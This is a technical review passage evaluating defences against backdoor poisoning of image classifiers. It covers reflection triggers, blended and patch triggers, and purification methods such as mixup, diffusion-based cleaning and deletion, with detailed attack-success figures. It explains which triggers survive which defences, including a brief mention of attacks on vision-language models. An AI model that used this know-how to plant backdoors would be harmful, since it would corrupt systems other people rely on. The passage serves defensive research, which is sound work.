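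The results in the table are almost certainly for the German signs, although both the text and the caption name the Chinese dataset, CTSRD. The undefended network in the table has the same clean accuracy and attack success rate as the network for German signs in the main results, whereas the network for Chinese signs had 95.01% and 91.70%. The attack success rate after reflection removal also matches the German result elsewhere in the paper, 85.01%, not the Chinese one, 83.09%. The difference matters because the attacker poisoned more than three times as large a share of the German training set as of the Chinese one.

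Total variation denoising, JPEG compression and pixel quantization (reducing the number of brightness levels) lowered the attack success rate by only 1.83, 0.69 and 0.66 percentage points, respectively. These small drops fit the earlier calculations for smooth reflections.

The reflection survives JPEG compression because its changes are smooth and extend over many pixels, not because they are large. On 500 Chinese signs, the reflections changed pixel values by a root mean square of about 9 levels out of 255. The fixed noise pattern in the earlier comparison changed them by a similar amount, 8 levels, but JPEG compression would round most of it away.

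The experiment provides less evidence about stronger filters. Liu and colleagues do not give the denoisers' settings, and the three filters changed clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Pixel quantization left clean accuracy unchanged at 86.30%, which would be unlikely if it had reduced each colour to eight levels, as Guo and colleagues did, so the setting may have been milder. A defender could have used stronger filters and accepted a larger loss of accuracy. The success of blurred reflections gives little reason to expect a good trade-off, but the experiment did not measure one.

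The experiments also applied the filters only to test images, which is an easier test of the defence than filtering training images. If the reflections survive well enough to activate an existing backdoor, a network trained on images filtered the same way would most likely still learn them.

### Why the quilting result is hard to interpret

With image quilting, the attack success rate was 89.09%, but clean accuracy fell to 11.35%. The network misclassified most signs without the trigger, so the trigger may have had little effect on its predictions for triggered images.

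If the network assigned every quilted image to the target class, the attack success rate would be 100% and clean accuracy would equal the target class's share of the test images. That share was about 16% in the training set, since poisoning 20% of the class meant poisoning 3.16% of the whole set. If the test set had a similar mix of classes, a network that always chose the target class, whatever the image, would have produced figures similar to those for quilting.

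The results omit the share of quilted images without a reflection that the network assigned to the target class. A share close to 89% would mean the trigger had little or no effect, while one close to zero would mean the backdoor survived a transformation that destroyed almost everything else. The test would also have been fairer if the network had been trained on quilted images, as in Guo and colleagues' work.

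### How much mixup helped

Mixup reduced the attack success rate from 91.67% to 87.08%. This was a larger reduction than any of the denoisers achieved, but about 95% of the successful attacks still worked. Mixup also improved clean accuracy, as it was designed to do, raising it to 87.79%, slightly above the 87.40% of the network trained without poisoning.

Even the small improvement may be partly chance. Liu and colleagues report a single result for each defence, without repeated training runs, and their dataset summary lists only the number of training images. If the test set had 1,000 images, chance could easily move a success rate of 90% by nearly two percentage points in either direction. Retraining adds variation too. When Liu and colleagues changed only the target class, the success rate of the undefended attack varied between 87.98% and 91.81%. The decrease with mixup is only slightly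 larger than that range.

According to the supplement's summary of the table, these methods can reduce the attack success rate by 4%. Mixup reduced it by 4.59 percentage points, but none of the denoisers came close to that.

Mixup did much better against random patches in *DP-InstaHide*, where it roughly halved the attack success rate with 10% of the target class poisoned. In the reflection experiment, the attacker poisoned 20% of the class, and the success rate without mixup was much higher. The two experiments also used different images and networks, and Liu and colleagues did not test mixup on a patch. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the difference comes from the type of trigger.

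The result counts against the idea that mixup's overlays would teach a network to ignore reflections. One possible reason is that mixup blended traffic signs with other traffic signs, while the attacker's reflections were selected photographs of everyday scenes. A network could learn to ignore faint signs but still associate faint street scenes or living rooms with the target class. An experiment with reflections taken from the traffic-sign dataset would test this explanation.

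Another possible reason is that mixup dilutes a reflection and its label together, as it does with a patch. The attack also uses reflections of widely varying strength, so weaker ones are not unusual in the training data. The two explanations are compatible, and the results in the table cannot distinguish between them.

Liu and colleagues also used only one mixup setting. They did not try blends of more than two images, although such blends made mixup stronger against some attacks without triggers. They did not test CutMix either, so the prediction that it loses most of its advantage over mixup when a trigger covers the whole image remains untested.

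The main paper's review of earlier work calls input denoising and mixup "effective defenses against backdoor attacks", citing Guo and colleagues for denoising and Zhang and colleagues for mixup, but neither study tested a backdoor. The supplement more cautiously describes the methods as mostly designed for adversarial attacks.

### Removing the trigger from the training images

Reflection removal had the largest effect in the table, but the attack still succeeded 85.01% of the time. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of defence more widely than the others, on all the datasets and four attacks. They assumed a defender who knows what type of trigger the attacker used, uses that knowledge to clean the poisoned training images, and retrains the network.

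Liu and colleagues used a different cleaning method for each attack. They replaced the *BadNets* patch with the average colour of three neighbouring areas. For the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues, they used non-local means, a denoiser that averages pixels whose surroundings look alike, even if they are far apart in the image. They subtracted the faint sine-wave stripes that the SIG attack adds. For their own attack, they used a neural network that separates a photograph from a reflection lying over it.

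The table shows the attack success rate before and after cleaning, in per cent.

| Dataset | Reflections | Stripes (SIG) | Clean-label | *BadNets* patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | 91.67 → 85.01 | 73.26 → 17.29 | 78.03 → 18.18 | 24.12 → 15.38 |
| Belgian signs | 85.70 → 77.78 | 51.86 → 0.88 | 46.25 → 8.33 | 11.40 → 0.75 |
| Chinese signs | 91.70 → 83.09 | 57.39 → 6.10 | 63.63 → 11.52 | 25.24 → 7.23 |
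| PubFig | 81.30 → 68.42 | 69.01 → 8.34 | 78.67 → 31.74 | 42.86 → 13.33 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 82.11 → 36.93 | 63.84 → 8.45 | 55.38 → 17.69 | 15.77 → 8.98 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 75.16 → 28.07 | 68.00 → 7.37 | 67.43 → 12.93 | 20.14 → 7.32 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between the attacks to their triggers, since the other three use fixed patterns while theirs uses varied reflections. This is plausible, but the four defenders had unequal information, so the comparison mixes how hard each trigger is to remove with how much the defender knew about it. The defender against stripes knew the exact pattern and could subtract it. The defender against reflections knew only that some photograph lay over the image and had to estimate which parts belonged to it.

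The clean-label column shows an ordinary denoiser working on poisoned training images. Non-local means is better suited to removing the distortions in Turner and colleagues' attack than to removing the patch. If it removed the distortions but left the patch, only a plain patch on correctly labelled images remained, which is a weak attack. The results fit this explanation fairly well. On every dataset, the clean-label attack after denoising was about as successful as the undefended *BadNets* patch, or less so. On the German signs, for example, the rates were 18.18% and 24.12% respectively.

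Reflection removal lowered the attack success rate far more on ImageNet than on the other datasets. On ImageNet, the rate fell from 82.11% to 36.93% with ResNet-34 and from 75.16% to 28.07% with DenseNet. On traffic signs, it never fell by more than nine percentage points.

In the supplement, Liu and colleagues suspect that ImageNet photographs contain a lot of natural noise, which weakens every kind of trigger and makes it easier to remove. They add that an attacker could respond by making the reflections stronger, but they did not test this.

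Only the reflection attack was unusually easy to remove on ImageNet, so the results do not support the idea that noise weakens every trigger more there. With ResNet-34 on ImageNet, cleaning removed 68% of the clean-label attack's success, compared with 77% to 82% on traffic signs. It removed 87% of the stripe attack's success, which is within the range of 76% to 98% for traffic signs.

The reflection-removal network itself is a more likely cause. Such networks are designed for ordinary photographs, like those in ImageNet. A closely cropped traffic sign or face gives the network much less context for separating the scene from the reflection. This explanation is also untested, because Liu and colleagues did not measure how well the network removed the reflections from each dataset.

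Whatever the cause, the ImageNet result is the best in the paper among defences that remove reflections from the training images. It suggests that a method that uses some information about what photographs look like can remove part of a trigger that simple filters leave intact. But the attack still succeeded on more than a quarter of the test images, and Liu and colleagues report clean accuracy after reflection removal only for the German signs. They also did not remove reflections from the test images, although a defender with a reflection-removal network could do so.

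### Mixup as a repair method

A later test of mixup against the reflection attack gave a very different result. *Neural Attention Distillation* reports that mixup reduced the attack success rate on German traffic signs from 95.16% to 8.76%. The two studies share an author, Xingjun Ma, and the later one used the reflection attack's published code.

Unlike the earlier study, the later one used mixup for repair, on clean images equal to 5% of the training data. The network had already learned the backdoor from poisoned data. The injection rate was 8%, apparently of the whole training set.

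| Repair method | Attack success rate (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.16 | 82.38 |
| Fine-tuning | 14.38 | 80.34 |
| Fine-pruning | 63.49 | 80.64 |
| Mode connectivity repair | 8.76 | 78.84 |
| Mixup | 8.76 | 77.84 |
| Cutout | 91.86 | 80.06 |
| Neural attention distillation | 3.18 | 80.73 |

Fine-tuning continues training the network on the clean images with ordinary augmentation. Fine-pruning removes neurons that respond little to clean images, then fine-tunes the network. Mode connectivity repair searches for a better network along a path between two sets of parameters. Neural attention distillation uses a fine-tuned copy of the network as a teacher and trains the original to respond to the same regions of the image.

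Plain fine-tuning had already reduced the attack success rate to 14.38%, so mixup accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Mixup reduced clean accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points.

Even so, mixup worked better against reflections than against the other five attacks in the study, where it left success rates between 52.11% and 99.11%. The highest rate was for a fixed pattern of random noise blended over the whole image. This agrees with the study's conclusion that augmentation has to resemble the trigger, since a mixup blend resembles a picture with a reflection but not one covered in fixed noise. Cutout, which had done better than mixup on small squares, did badly on reflections.

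This may reconcile the 8.76% with the 87.08% in the earlier study. During repair, the images in each blend determine its label, and none of them carries the attacker's reflections. The network can therefore learn, without counterexamples, that a faint second image is little evidence of the target class. During training on poisoned data, the reflections keep appearing with the target label, and the network has to fit those images as well. Mixup may therefore help a network forget a reflection backdoor but be unable to stop it from learning one.

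Some details of the table call for caution, however. Mixup and mode connectivity repair have exactly the same attack success rate, and their clean accuracies differ by exactly one percentage point, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The cutout result is also odd. Fine-tuning with random crops, flips and cutout squares of 9 by 9 pixels removed most of the backdoor, but the separate cutout test, which used squares of 3 by 3 pixels, removed almost none of it. If such a small change in procedure can move the attack success rate from 14% to 92%, a single figure for mixup is weak evidence.

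The results for fine-tuning also differ between studies. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of their network, at a learning rate of 0.0001, and the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time after 15 passes over the clean images. They concluded that reflections are hard to erase because they are a natural kind of feature. *Neural Attention Distillation* started with a learning rate of 0.1 and changed much more than the last layer, and the backdoor was evidently less durable than the first experiment suggested.

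### What a reflection does after the backdoor is gone

Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, tested the reflection attack with a ResNet-18 on three datasets. Their defence trains a second network on the first network's predicted probabilities, excluding the labelled class, and then has the two networks learn from each other using a few clean images. They did not test mixup or any denoiser. Their results are still useful because they include poison accuracy, which Liu and colleagues did not report.

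The attack was much less reliable in these experiments. When Huo and Wolter poisoned 80% of the target class, the attack success rate was 90.69% on CIFAR-10 but only 64.76% on German traffic signs, where Liu and colleagues had reached 91.67% by poisoning 20% of the class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the success rate stayed below 20% even when every image in the target class carried a reflection.

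Differences between the datasets probably explain part of this. Liu and colleagues kept only German signs at least 100 pixels wide and high, which left 4,772 training images in 13 classes, while Huo and Wolter used 35,288 images in all 43 classes. In the larger set, even 80% of the target class made up less than 5% of the training images.

The attack was also easier to notice on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was 85.27%, compared with about 92% for networks with other backdoors. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect might have become suspicious.

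Huo and Wolter compared their method with five other ways of repairing the network, using clean images equal to 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, all six methods cut the attack success rate to between 2.16% and 9.28%, but poison accuracy, the share of reflected images classified correctly, was only 39.66% to 44.07%. On the German signs, their own method left an attack success rate of 8.86%, compared with 23.73% to 30.79% for the others, and poison accuracy ranged from 41.01% to 51.48%.

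The trigger itself seems to make the blended images hard to classify, as Huo and Wolter suggest. After the same repairs on CIFAR-10, networks correctly classified 84% to 89% of images with a *BadNets* patch, since a small patch hides little of the picture. A reflection interferes with the whole image, even after the backdoor has been removed.

Repairing the network or preventing the backdoor therefore solves only part of the problem with reflections. The defender also has to remove the reflection from the test image or train the network to classify the image correctly despite it. Mixup might help with this training because its blends train a network to recognise overlaid images, but neither study of mixup and reflections measured poison accuracy.

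Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment in which Liu and colleagues retrained a network with mixup on images poisoned with reflections, though several later comparisons could have included it. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* tests mixup and CutMix as parts of a larger defence against five attacks, and cites the reflection attack but does not test it. In *REFINE*, Chen and colleagues compare ShrinkPad and newer purification methods on seven attacks, none of which uses reflections. The trigger most like a reflection in recent work on purification is the same picture blended over every poisoned image. It covers the whole image, as a reflection does, but doesn't vary between images.

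## Purifying images with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network that has learned from many images how to turn noise back into a picture. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion work this way. Unlike blur and JPEG compression, a diffusion model uses information about what photographs usually look like. A defender can add noise to a suspicious image and have the model rebuild it, hoping to recover the object without the trigger.

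### Adding noise and removing it

The forward process damages the image. At each step $t$ it fades the image slightly and adds random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x^t = \sqrt{1-\beta^t}\,x^{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta^t}\,\varepsilon.$$

The small numbers $\beta^t$ set how much noise each step adds. The first $T$ steps combine into a single formula,

$$x^T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,x^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\beta^t).$$

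During training, the network $\varepsilon_\theta$ receives images with different amounts of noise and learns to predict the noise, by minimising $\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x^t, t)\rVert^2$. The reverse process uses these predictions to remove the noise step by step:

$$x^{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta^t}}\left(x^t - \frac{\beta^t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x^t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z,$$

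where $z$ is a little fresh noise. An image generator starts from pure noise, usually at step 1,000. For purification, the defender stops the forward process much earlier, while the noisy image still shows roughly what it depicts.

With the usual noise schedule for CIFAR-10, 150 noising steps reduce the image's contrast to about 89% of the original and add noise with a standard deviation of about 59 brightness levels out of 255. Noise one third as strong left the patch attack's success rate at 100% in the test by Li and colleagues.

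Even this much noise hides only some triggers. A fixed pattern that changes each pixel by 8 levels practically disappears, and only a model that had learned the exact pattern could detect it. A white 4 by 4 patch on a mid-grey background still differs from the background by about 113 levels, while the noise averaged over the patch is about 15. A smooth reflection that brightens wide areas by 0.12 still adds about 27 levels, against noise of about 7 averaged over an 8 by 8 pixel block.

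The reverse process therefore has to remove much of the trigger, by replacing whatever is unlikely in a natural photograph. A white square in the corner of a bird picture is more unlikely than a faint second scene, because some ordinary photographs contain reflections, so diffusion purification should work better on patches and noise than on reflections.

The number of noising steps sets the trade-off between removing the trigger and keeping the image's content. In a photo of a bird, too little noise lets the diffusion model restore the trigger along with the bird, while too much forces it to generate missing details and may turn the bird into something else.

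### Cleaning a training set with DataElixir

Zhou and colleagues designed DataElixir for poisoned training sets. It uses the noise both to find poisoned images and to repair them. The defender first trains an ordinary classifier on the poisoned data, so the classifier learns the backdoor. Each training image then goes through five rounds of 150 forward and 150 reverse diffusion steps. DataElixir keeps the last ten images from each round and has the backdoored classifier label all 50.

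Suppose a stop sign has a yellow square and the false label "speed limit". The classifier predicts "speed limit" while the square is visible and "stop" once it disappears. The prediction for a clean speed-limit sign should stay the same throughout. DataElixir treats an image as suspicious if the second most common prediction appears at least five times among the 50. If nearly all the predictions agree with each other but not with the given label, the trigger probably disappeared in the first round, and DataElixir treats the image as poisoned.

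Noise also changes the model's predictions for some clean images, so the next step is to find the target class. DataElixir groups the flagged images by their given label. The target class should have more flagged images than the others, and their new predictions should be more varied because the attacker took the images from many classes. On poisoned CIFAR-10 sets, the target class had an average anomaly score of 5.43, above the threshold of 2. On an unpoisoned set, the highest score was 1.70, so the method raised no false alarm.

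DataElixir replaces only the flagged images that carry the target label. The rest of the training set keeps its original images and labels, which helps explain why cleaning reduces clean accuracy so little. For each image it replaces, it ranks the 50 versions by how much they differ from the original in pixels and in the classifier's features. It picks one that differs more than most, since a version very close to the original may still contain the trigger.

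After a dirty-label attack, a repaired image also needs a new label, since it still has the attacker's false one. If all versions of an image get the same new class, DataElixir uses that class. For the other suspicious images, it trains a new classifier on the data it has already cleaned and compares this classifier's prediction with the most common prediction among the 50 versions. It adds the images whose two predictions match to the cleaned data, trains the classifier further, and uses it to label the rest.

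When Zhou and colleagues replaced their labelling method with a simpler one, the attack success rate rose by 62.90 percentage points. It rose by 97.71 points when they replaced their rule for choosing the image.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the whole training set poisoned. The Blended attack lays a single picture or noise pattern faintly over the whole image, and the LF attack adds a smooth pattern.

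| Attack | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Correct labels after cleaning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 99.96 | 0.73 | 92.39 | 93.24 | 98.74 |
| Blended | 98.76 | 1.11 | 93.22 | 93.15 | 98.07 |
| LF | 99.48 | 4.61 | 92.94 | 93.65 | 97.95 |
| Clean-label | 98.98 | 1.91 | 93.85 | 93.37 | 96.15 |
| Average of eight attacks | 97.36 | 1.51 | 93.09 | 93.35 | 98.10 |

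These results are far better than those of any fixed transformation or mixing method on poisoned training data, and they hold for triggers that cover the whole image. The smooth pattern was the hardest to remove. Like a blurred reflection, it has no fine detail for the noise to destroy.

Relabelling introduced errors in the clean-label attack, where the attacker had left every label correct. After cleaning, nearly 4% of the labels were wrong, the highest share for any attack, but clean accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

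DataElixir requires a lot of computation. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, five rounds of 150 reverse steps require 37.5 million passes through the diffusion network. Producing the 50 versions takes about 65% of the total run time, but the work can run in parallel. When Zhou and colleagues trained new classifiers on the cleaned datasets, the average attack success rate was 1.13%, with 93.05% clean accuracy.

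### When the diffusion model has learned the trigger

A defender who distrusts a dataset may have no trusted data for training a diffusion model. Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when the diffusion model's own training data contains the *BadNets* patch. DataElixir then failed against that patch, with an attack success rate of 99.76%. Against four other triggers, the same diffusion model worked as well as before, with attack success rates between 0.71% and 1.54%.

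This supports the idea that purification removes what is unlikely in the diffusion model's training data. Once white squares were common there, the reverse process was more likely to restore them. About 85% of the poisoned images still received a new label, but around 700 kept the attacker's label, which was enough to plant the backdoor.

The subject of the diffusion model's training photographs matters less. With a model trained on celebrity faces, attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed below 1.4% for five attacks. Clean accuracy fell to between 89% and 91%, since a model trained on faces is less able to restore trucks and frogs. A defender without trustworthy data of the right kind can therefore use a public model trained on other subjects. Zhou and colleagues also suggest training on data from many untrusted sources, so that no single trigger is common.

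### Cleaning every training image with PureGen

DataElixir needs a working backdoor to find the poisoned images. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) avoids having to find them by purifying the entire training set, without changing the labels. It then trains the classifier as usual and does not purify test images.

Bhat and colleagues compare two purifiers. The diffusion version uses only 75 steps, which adds noise of about 31 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They also train their diffusion model on only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise levels, which makes it worse at generating new images but better at repairing existing ones.

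The other purifier is an energy-based model, a network that gives each image a number $\mathcal{G}_\theta(x)$, called its energy. Natural images should have low energy and unusual ones high energy. The purifier moves the image towards lower energy in small, noisy steps:

$$x_{\tau+\Delta\tau} = x_\tau - \Delta\tau\,\nabla_x \mathcal{G}_\theta(x_\tau) + \sqrt{2\Delta\tau}\;\varepsilon_\tau.$$

After about 150 such steps, or 75 diffusion steps, a purified poisoned image was closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version. Further steps mainly removed image content.

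The main backdoor test used Narcissus, a clean-label attack with a calculated pattern that changes each pixel by at most 8 levels. The attacker poisoned 1% of the whole training set. Bhat and colleagues ran the attack against each of the ten classes in turn, on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same classes. The table gives the average attack success rate and the rate for the worst-protected class.

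| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack success, average / worst class (%) | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy (%) | CINIC-10: attack success, average / worst class (%) | CINIC-10: clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95 / 93.59 | 94.89 | 62.06 / 90.79 | 86.32 |
| JPEG compression | 1.78 / 4.13 | 92.94 | 18.89 / 92.12 | 81.06 |
| Diffusion | 1.64 / 2.83 | 90.99 | 4.76 / 7.74 | 79.35 |
| Energy-based | 1.39 / 2.50 | 92.92 | 7.73 / 29.48 | 82.37 |

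On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression of the training images did almost as well as the generative models, which fits the earlier calculation that JPEG rounds most faint noise to zero. JPEG was less reliable on CINIC-10, where it gave no protection for at least one target class. Diffusion gave the lowest attack success rates on that dataset but also the lowest clean accuracy.

Purification was less effective against stronger attacks. When the attacker poisoned the whole target class, attack success was 6.38% with diffusion and 52.48% with the energy-based model. When the attacker also doubled the pattern's strength to 16 levels, the rates rose to 69.38% and 77.50%. Alternating between the two purifiers several times reduced success to 53.79%, which is far too high for a useful defence. A 16-level pattern is only just visible, and many reflections are stronger.

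Bhat and colleagues also trained the purifiers on poisoned data, with Narcissus patterns in all ten classes. Unlike DataElixir with the white patch, the diffusion version kept working, with attack success rates between 1.57% and 4.79%. The energy-based version did nearly as well, except that the stronger pattern succeeded 17.73% of the time when the purifier's training data contained it. DataElixir may have done worse because a bold patch remains visible through the noise and leads the model to restore it, while a faint pattern mostly does not.

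The diffusion version took 4,181 seconds to purify CIFAR-10, slightly longer than training one classifier, and the energy-based version took 923 seconds.

Some of the same researchers later replaced the many steps with a single pass. In *PUREVQ-GAN*, Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025) compress each image into an 8-by-8 grid of codes, each the closest match from a list of 512, and rebuild the image from those codes. A faint trigger has little influence on which code is closest. Against Narcissus on CIFAR-10, attack success was 1.64% and clean accuracy was 94.61%. Purification was more than 50 times faster than with the iterative methods.

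However, the reported image quality is surprisingly high for a grid of this size, which holds only 72 bytes. Branch and colleagues report that the rebuilt images differ from the originals by less than three brightness levels on average. The network in the main experiments may have used a finer grid than the one they describe. They also tested only faint perturbations, so the results do not carry over to patches or reflections.

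### Cleaning test images

A defender who cleans only test images has no labels to correct, but the purifier has to preserve the content well enough for the backdoored model to recognise it.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, proposed ZIP, which blurs the image to break up the trigger, then uses a pre-trained diffusion model to fill in the detail that the blur removed. SampDetox, which *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes and uses as a baseline, works in two stages. It first adds weak noise to the whole image to remove faint triggers. It then looks for visible triggers by checking which regions changed in structure, and applies strong noise to those regions. A diffusion model restores the image in both stages.

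BDMAE, from *Mask and Restore*, repaints a suspicious region with a masked autoencoder instead of a diffusion model. The autoencoder is trained to fill in missing parts of images. The paper's full title limits the method to "local attacks", which suggests that it will have difficulty with triggers that cover the whole image.

SemPurify, the method Yu and colleagues propose, gives the diffusion model extra information about the picture. A tagging model first produces two descriptions of the suspicious image. One is a list of words, such as "church", "tower" and "sky". The other is an embedding, a long list of numbers that records finer visual features. SemPurify then blurs the image and uses Stable Diffusion to restore it, with the blurred image guiding the layout and the two descriptions guiding the content.

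This works only if the descriptions do not name the class that the trigger is meant to produce. In one example, a patch made the classifier label a church as a dog, but the tagging model did not include "dog" among its tags for the picture. The tagging model was trained separately, so it had not learned to associate the patch with dogs.

The embedding is less safe than the words because it records more of the image's appearance. Yu and colleagues tested the two separately and together on Imagenette, with a faint cartoon as the trigger. With the words alone, attack success was 0.31%, but poison accuracy was 60.22% because the restored pictures had lost too much detail. With the embedding alone, attack success was 6.96% and poison accuracy was 72.58%. With both, attack success was 6.11% and poison accuracy was 77.65%. The embedding probably preserves some of the cartoon along with the real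 content.

### Patches and overlaid pictures

Yu and colleagues compared these methods on backdoored ResNet-34 networks, with 5% of the training data poisoned. They ran DataElixir on test images only. Besides the *BadNets* patch, they used two triggers that cover the whole image: Blended, which mixes in 20% of a random noise image, and Semantic Blended, which mixes in 10% of a cartoon (Hello Kitty for CIFAR-10). Each cell in the table gives attack success and poison accuracy on CIFAR-10.

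| Defence | *BadNets* patch (%) | Blended noise (%) | Blended cartoon (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 / 10.00 | 100.00 / 10.00 | 99.62 / 10.31 | |
| BDMAE | 0.66 / 86.17 | 30.51 / 30.11 | 97.00 / 2.80 | 0.21 |
| ZIP | 0.90 / 82.13 | 1.60 / 58.14 | 1.23 / 75.82 | 1.04 |
| DataElixir | 0.96 / 71.30 | 0.97 / 64.84 | 0.89 / 68.14 | 15.29 |
| SampDetox | 1.04 / 76.11 | 0.72 / 69.17 | 1.19 / 72.79 | 12.21 |
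| SemPurify | 0.90 / 86.18 | 1.17 / 82.84 | 2.37 / 83.16 | 0.51 |

The times are for larger images, 256 by 256 pixels, on an A100 graphics processor.

BDMAE had the lowest attack success against the patch but by far the highest against the cartoon. The cartoon covers the whole image, so repainting one region leaves the rest of the trigger in place. All four diffusion methods kept attack success below 2.5% against both triggers.

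The diffusion methods differ more in poison accuracy. For each of the three triggers, SemPurify restored the right answer for at least 82% of images. DataElixir did so for 65% to 71%, although its clean accuracy stayed between 84% and 88%. DataElixir doesn't change images it classifies as clean, so it damages only the ones it repairs. Choosing a version that differs clearly from the original may add to this damage. A slightly distorted image of a bird is still useful for training, but the model may misclassify it at test time.

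Results on the other two datasets were less uniform. The next table shows attack success for the cartoon and the noise image.

| Defence | Cartoon, German signs (%) | Cartoon, Imagenette (%) | Noise, Imagenette (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.95 | 84.44 | 99.77 |
| BDMAE | 98.20 | 0.68 | 57.03 |
| ZIP | 11.55 | 15.77 | 4.58 |
| DataElixir | 6.04 | 1.30 | 96.66 |
| SampDetox | 10.41 | 1.19 | 97.71 |
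| SemPurify | 5.27 | 6.11 | 0.28 |

DataElixir and SampDetox almost completely failed against blended noise on Imagenette, though both had removed it from the smaller images in CIFAR-10. ZIP and SemPurify, which begin with a blur, still worked; blurring is effective against fine noise. Clean accuracy with DataElixir was the same as without a defence, so it may have classified nearly all the images as clean and left them unchanged. SampDetox did purify the images, but Yu and colleagues found visible noise in the results.

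The other surprise is BDMAE's attack success rate of 0.68% for the cartoon on Imagenette. Its poison accuracy there was only 42.71%, so the repainting stopped the attack without restoring the content.

SemPurify had the highest average poison accuracy on all three datasets, between 82% and 86%. But it reduced average clean accuracy on the German signs from 98.08% to 90.81%, and it needs 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than three times as much as any other method in the comparison. These results come from SemPurify's inventors, and independent tests can turn out worse, as they did for ZIP in *BadToken* (2025), an attack on models that describe images in words. After purification with ZIP, patch triggers often kept enough of their features to activate the backdoor.

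### From a cartoon to a reflection

None of these studies tested the reflection attack, so the blended cartoon has to serve as a proxy. Like a reflection, the cartoon is faint and has shapes and edges. At a strength of 10%, it changes each pixel by at most about 25 levels.

The cartoon is probably easier to purify than the reflections. It is identical in every image, so the network may have learned a precise pattern that stops working after small changes. A network trained on varied reflections has to recognise what they have in common, so a weaker or slightly altered reflection in a restored image may still activate the backdoor.

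Reflections occur naturally in photographs, whereas a cartoon looks out of place, so the diffusion model may be less likely to remove a reflection. SemPurify's tagging model could make this worse. If the image contains a clear enough reflection of a street scene, the tagging model may tag it with "street" or "car", and Stable Diffusion would then restore those objects.

A failure on the cartoon is therefore more informative than a success. BDMAE would very likely also fail on reflections over small images. ZIP, DataElixir and SemPurify have low enough rates to be worth testing on reflections, but their rates there would probably be higher. Poison accuracy would need particular attention because Huo and Wolter found that reflections make images hard to classify even after a repair has removed the backdoor.

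Cleaning a training set that contains reflections would be harder still. DataElixir's best evidence here, 1.11% for Blended and 4.61% for the smooth LF pattern, comes from attacks with false labels. The reflection attack uses correct labels, so removing the reflection would often leave the classifier's answer unchanged. A speed-limit sign, for example, would be classified as "speed limit" both before and after purification, so DataElixir would not flag the image and the reflection would stay in the training set. DataElixir did succeed against one clean-label attack, but that attack distorts the images so that they are hard to recognise without the trigger, which reflections do less. PureGen does not depend on label changes, but it had difficulty with patterns of 16 levels, which suggests that reflections would often survive.

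### Repairing or deleting poisoned images

A defender who can identify poisoned images could just delete them. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses "dataset purification" to mean deletion. Deleting an image leaves no remnant of the trigger and no doubtful label, and it doesn't require a generative model that might contain the trigger.

In a dirty-label attack, deleting the flagged images removes little clean data. If DataElixir deleted the images it flags instead of repairing them, a CIFAR-10 set with 10% poisoned images would lose about 4,900 poisoned images and 600 clean ones, leaving about 44,500. Zhou and colleagues compared DataElixir with filters that find far fewer poisoned images. Spectral Signatures, for example, found 61% on average, against 98% for DataElixir. This comparison shows that DataElixir detects poisoned images better than those filters do, but it does not show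 that repairing the images works better than deleting them.

Repairing images has a clearer advantage over deleting them when the attacker has poisoned a large share of one class while keeping the labels correct. Deletion would leave the network with few or no examples of that class. Mistakes also do less harm with repair, because a clean image usually remains useful after being repaired unnecessarily.

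Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, show what deletion can currently achieve. They assume that an expert has inspected a few images closely enough to be sure which are poisoned. On CIFAR-10, they use just 22 verified images: two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, measures how similar each remaining image is to the verified ones. The estimated probability that image $i$ is poisoned is

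$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity to verified image $j$, $g_j$ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the closest images dominate. SAGE deletes every image with a value of 0.5 or more. This takes four minutes for 50,000 images.

Han and colleagues tested four clean-label backdoors, each with 10% of the target class poisoned. In three of them, the attacker also chose the images that would make the most effective poisons.

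| Trigger | No defence: attack success (%) | SAGE: attack success (%) | SAGE: clean accuracy (%) | FLARE: attack success (%) | FLARE: clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus pattern | 91.20 | 13.10 | 92.81 | 4.52 | 53.64 |
| *BadNets* patch | 89.70 | 27.20 | 94.94 | 6.99 | 55.07 |
| Stripes (SIG) | 93.72 | 34.00 | 94.01 | 7.17 | 49.41 |
| Blended picture | 93.83 | 46.20 | 94.67 | 10.23 | 45.86 |

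FLARE stopped most attacks but deleted so much clean data that the classifier was wrong about half the time. SAGE preserved clean accuracy, but every attack still succeeded at least 13% of the time.

Repair looks better on the one backdoor tested against both approaches. With PureGen, Narcissus at the same poisoning rate succeeded at most 2.83% of the time on any CIFAR-10 class, and its average success rate was 7.35% or less when the pattern was twice as strong. Han and colleagues used the attack's default settings, which may differ from those in *PureGen*, so the comparison is only rough. PureGen also needs no verified images, but it lowers clean accuracy by about as much as SAGE does, or more.

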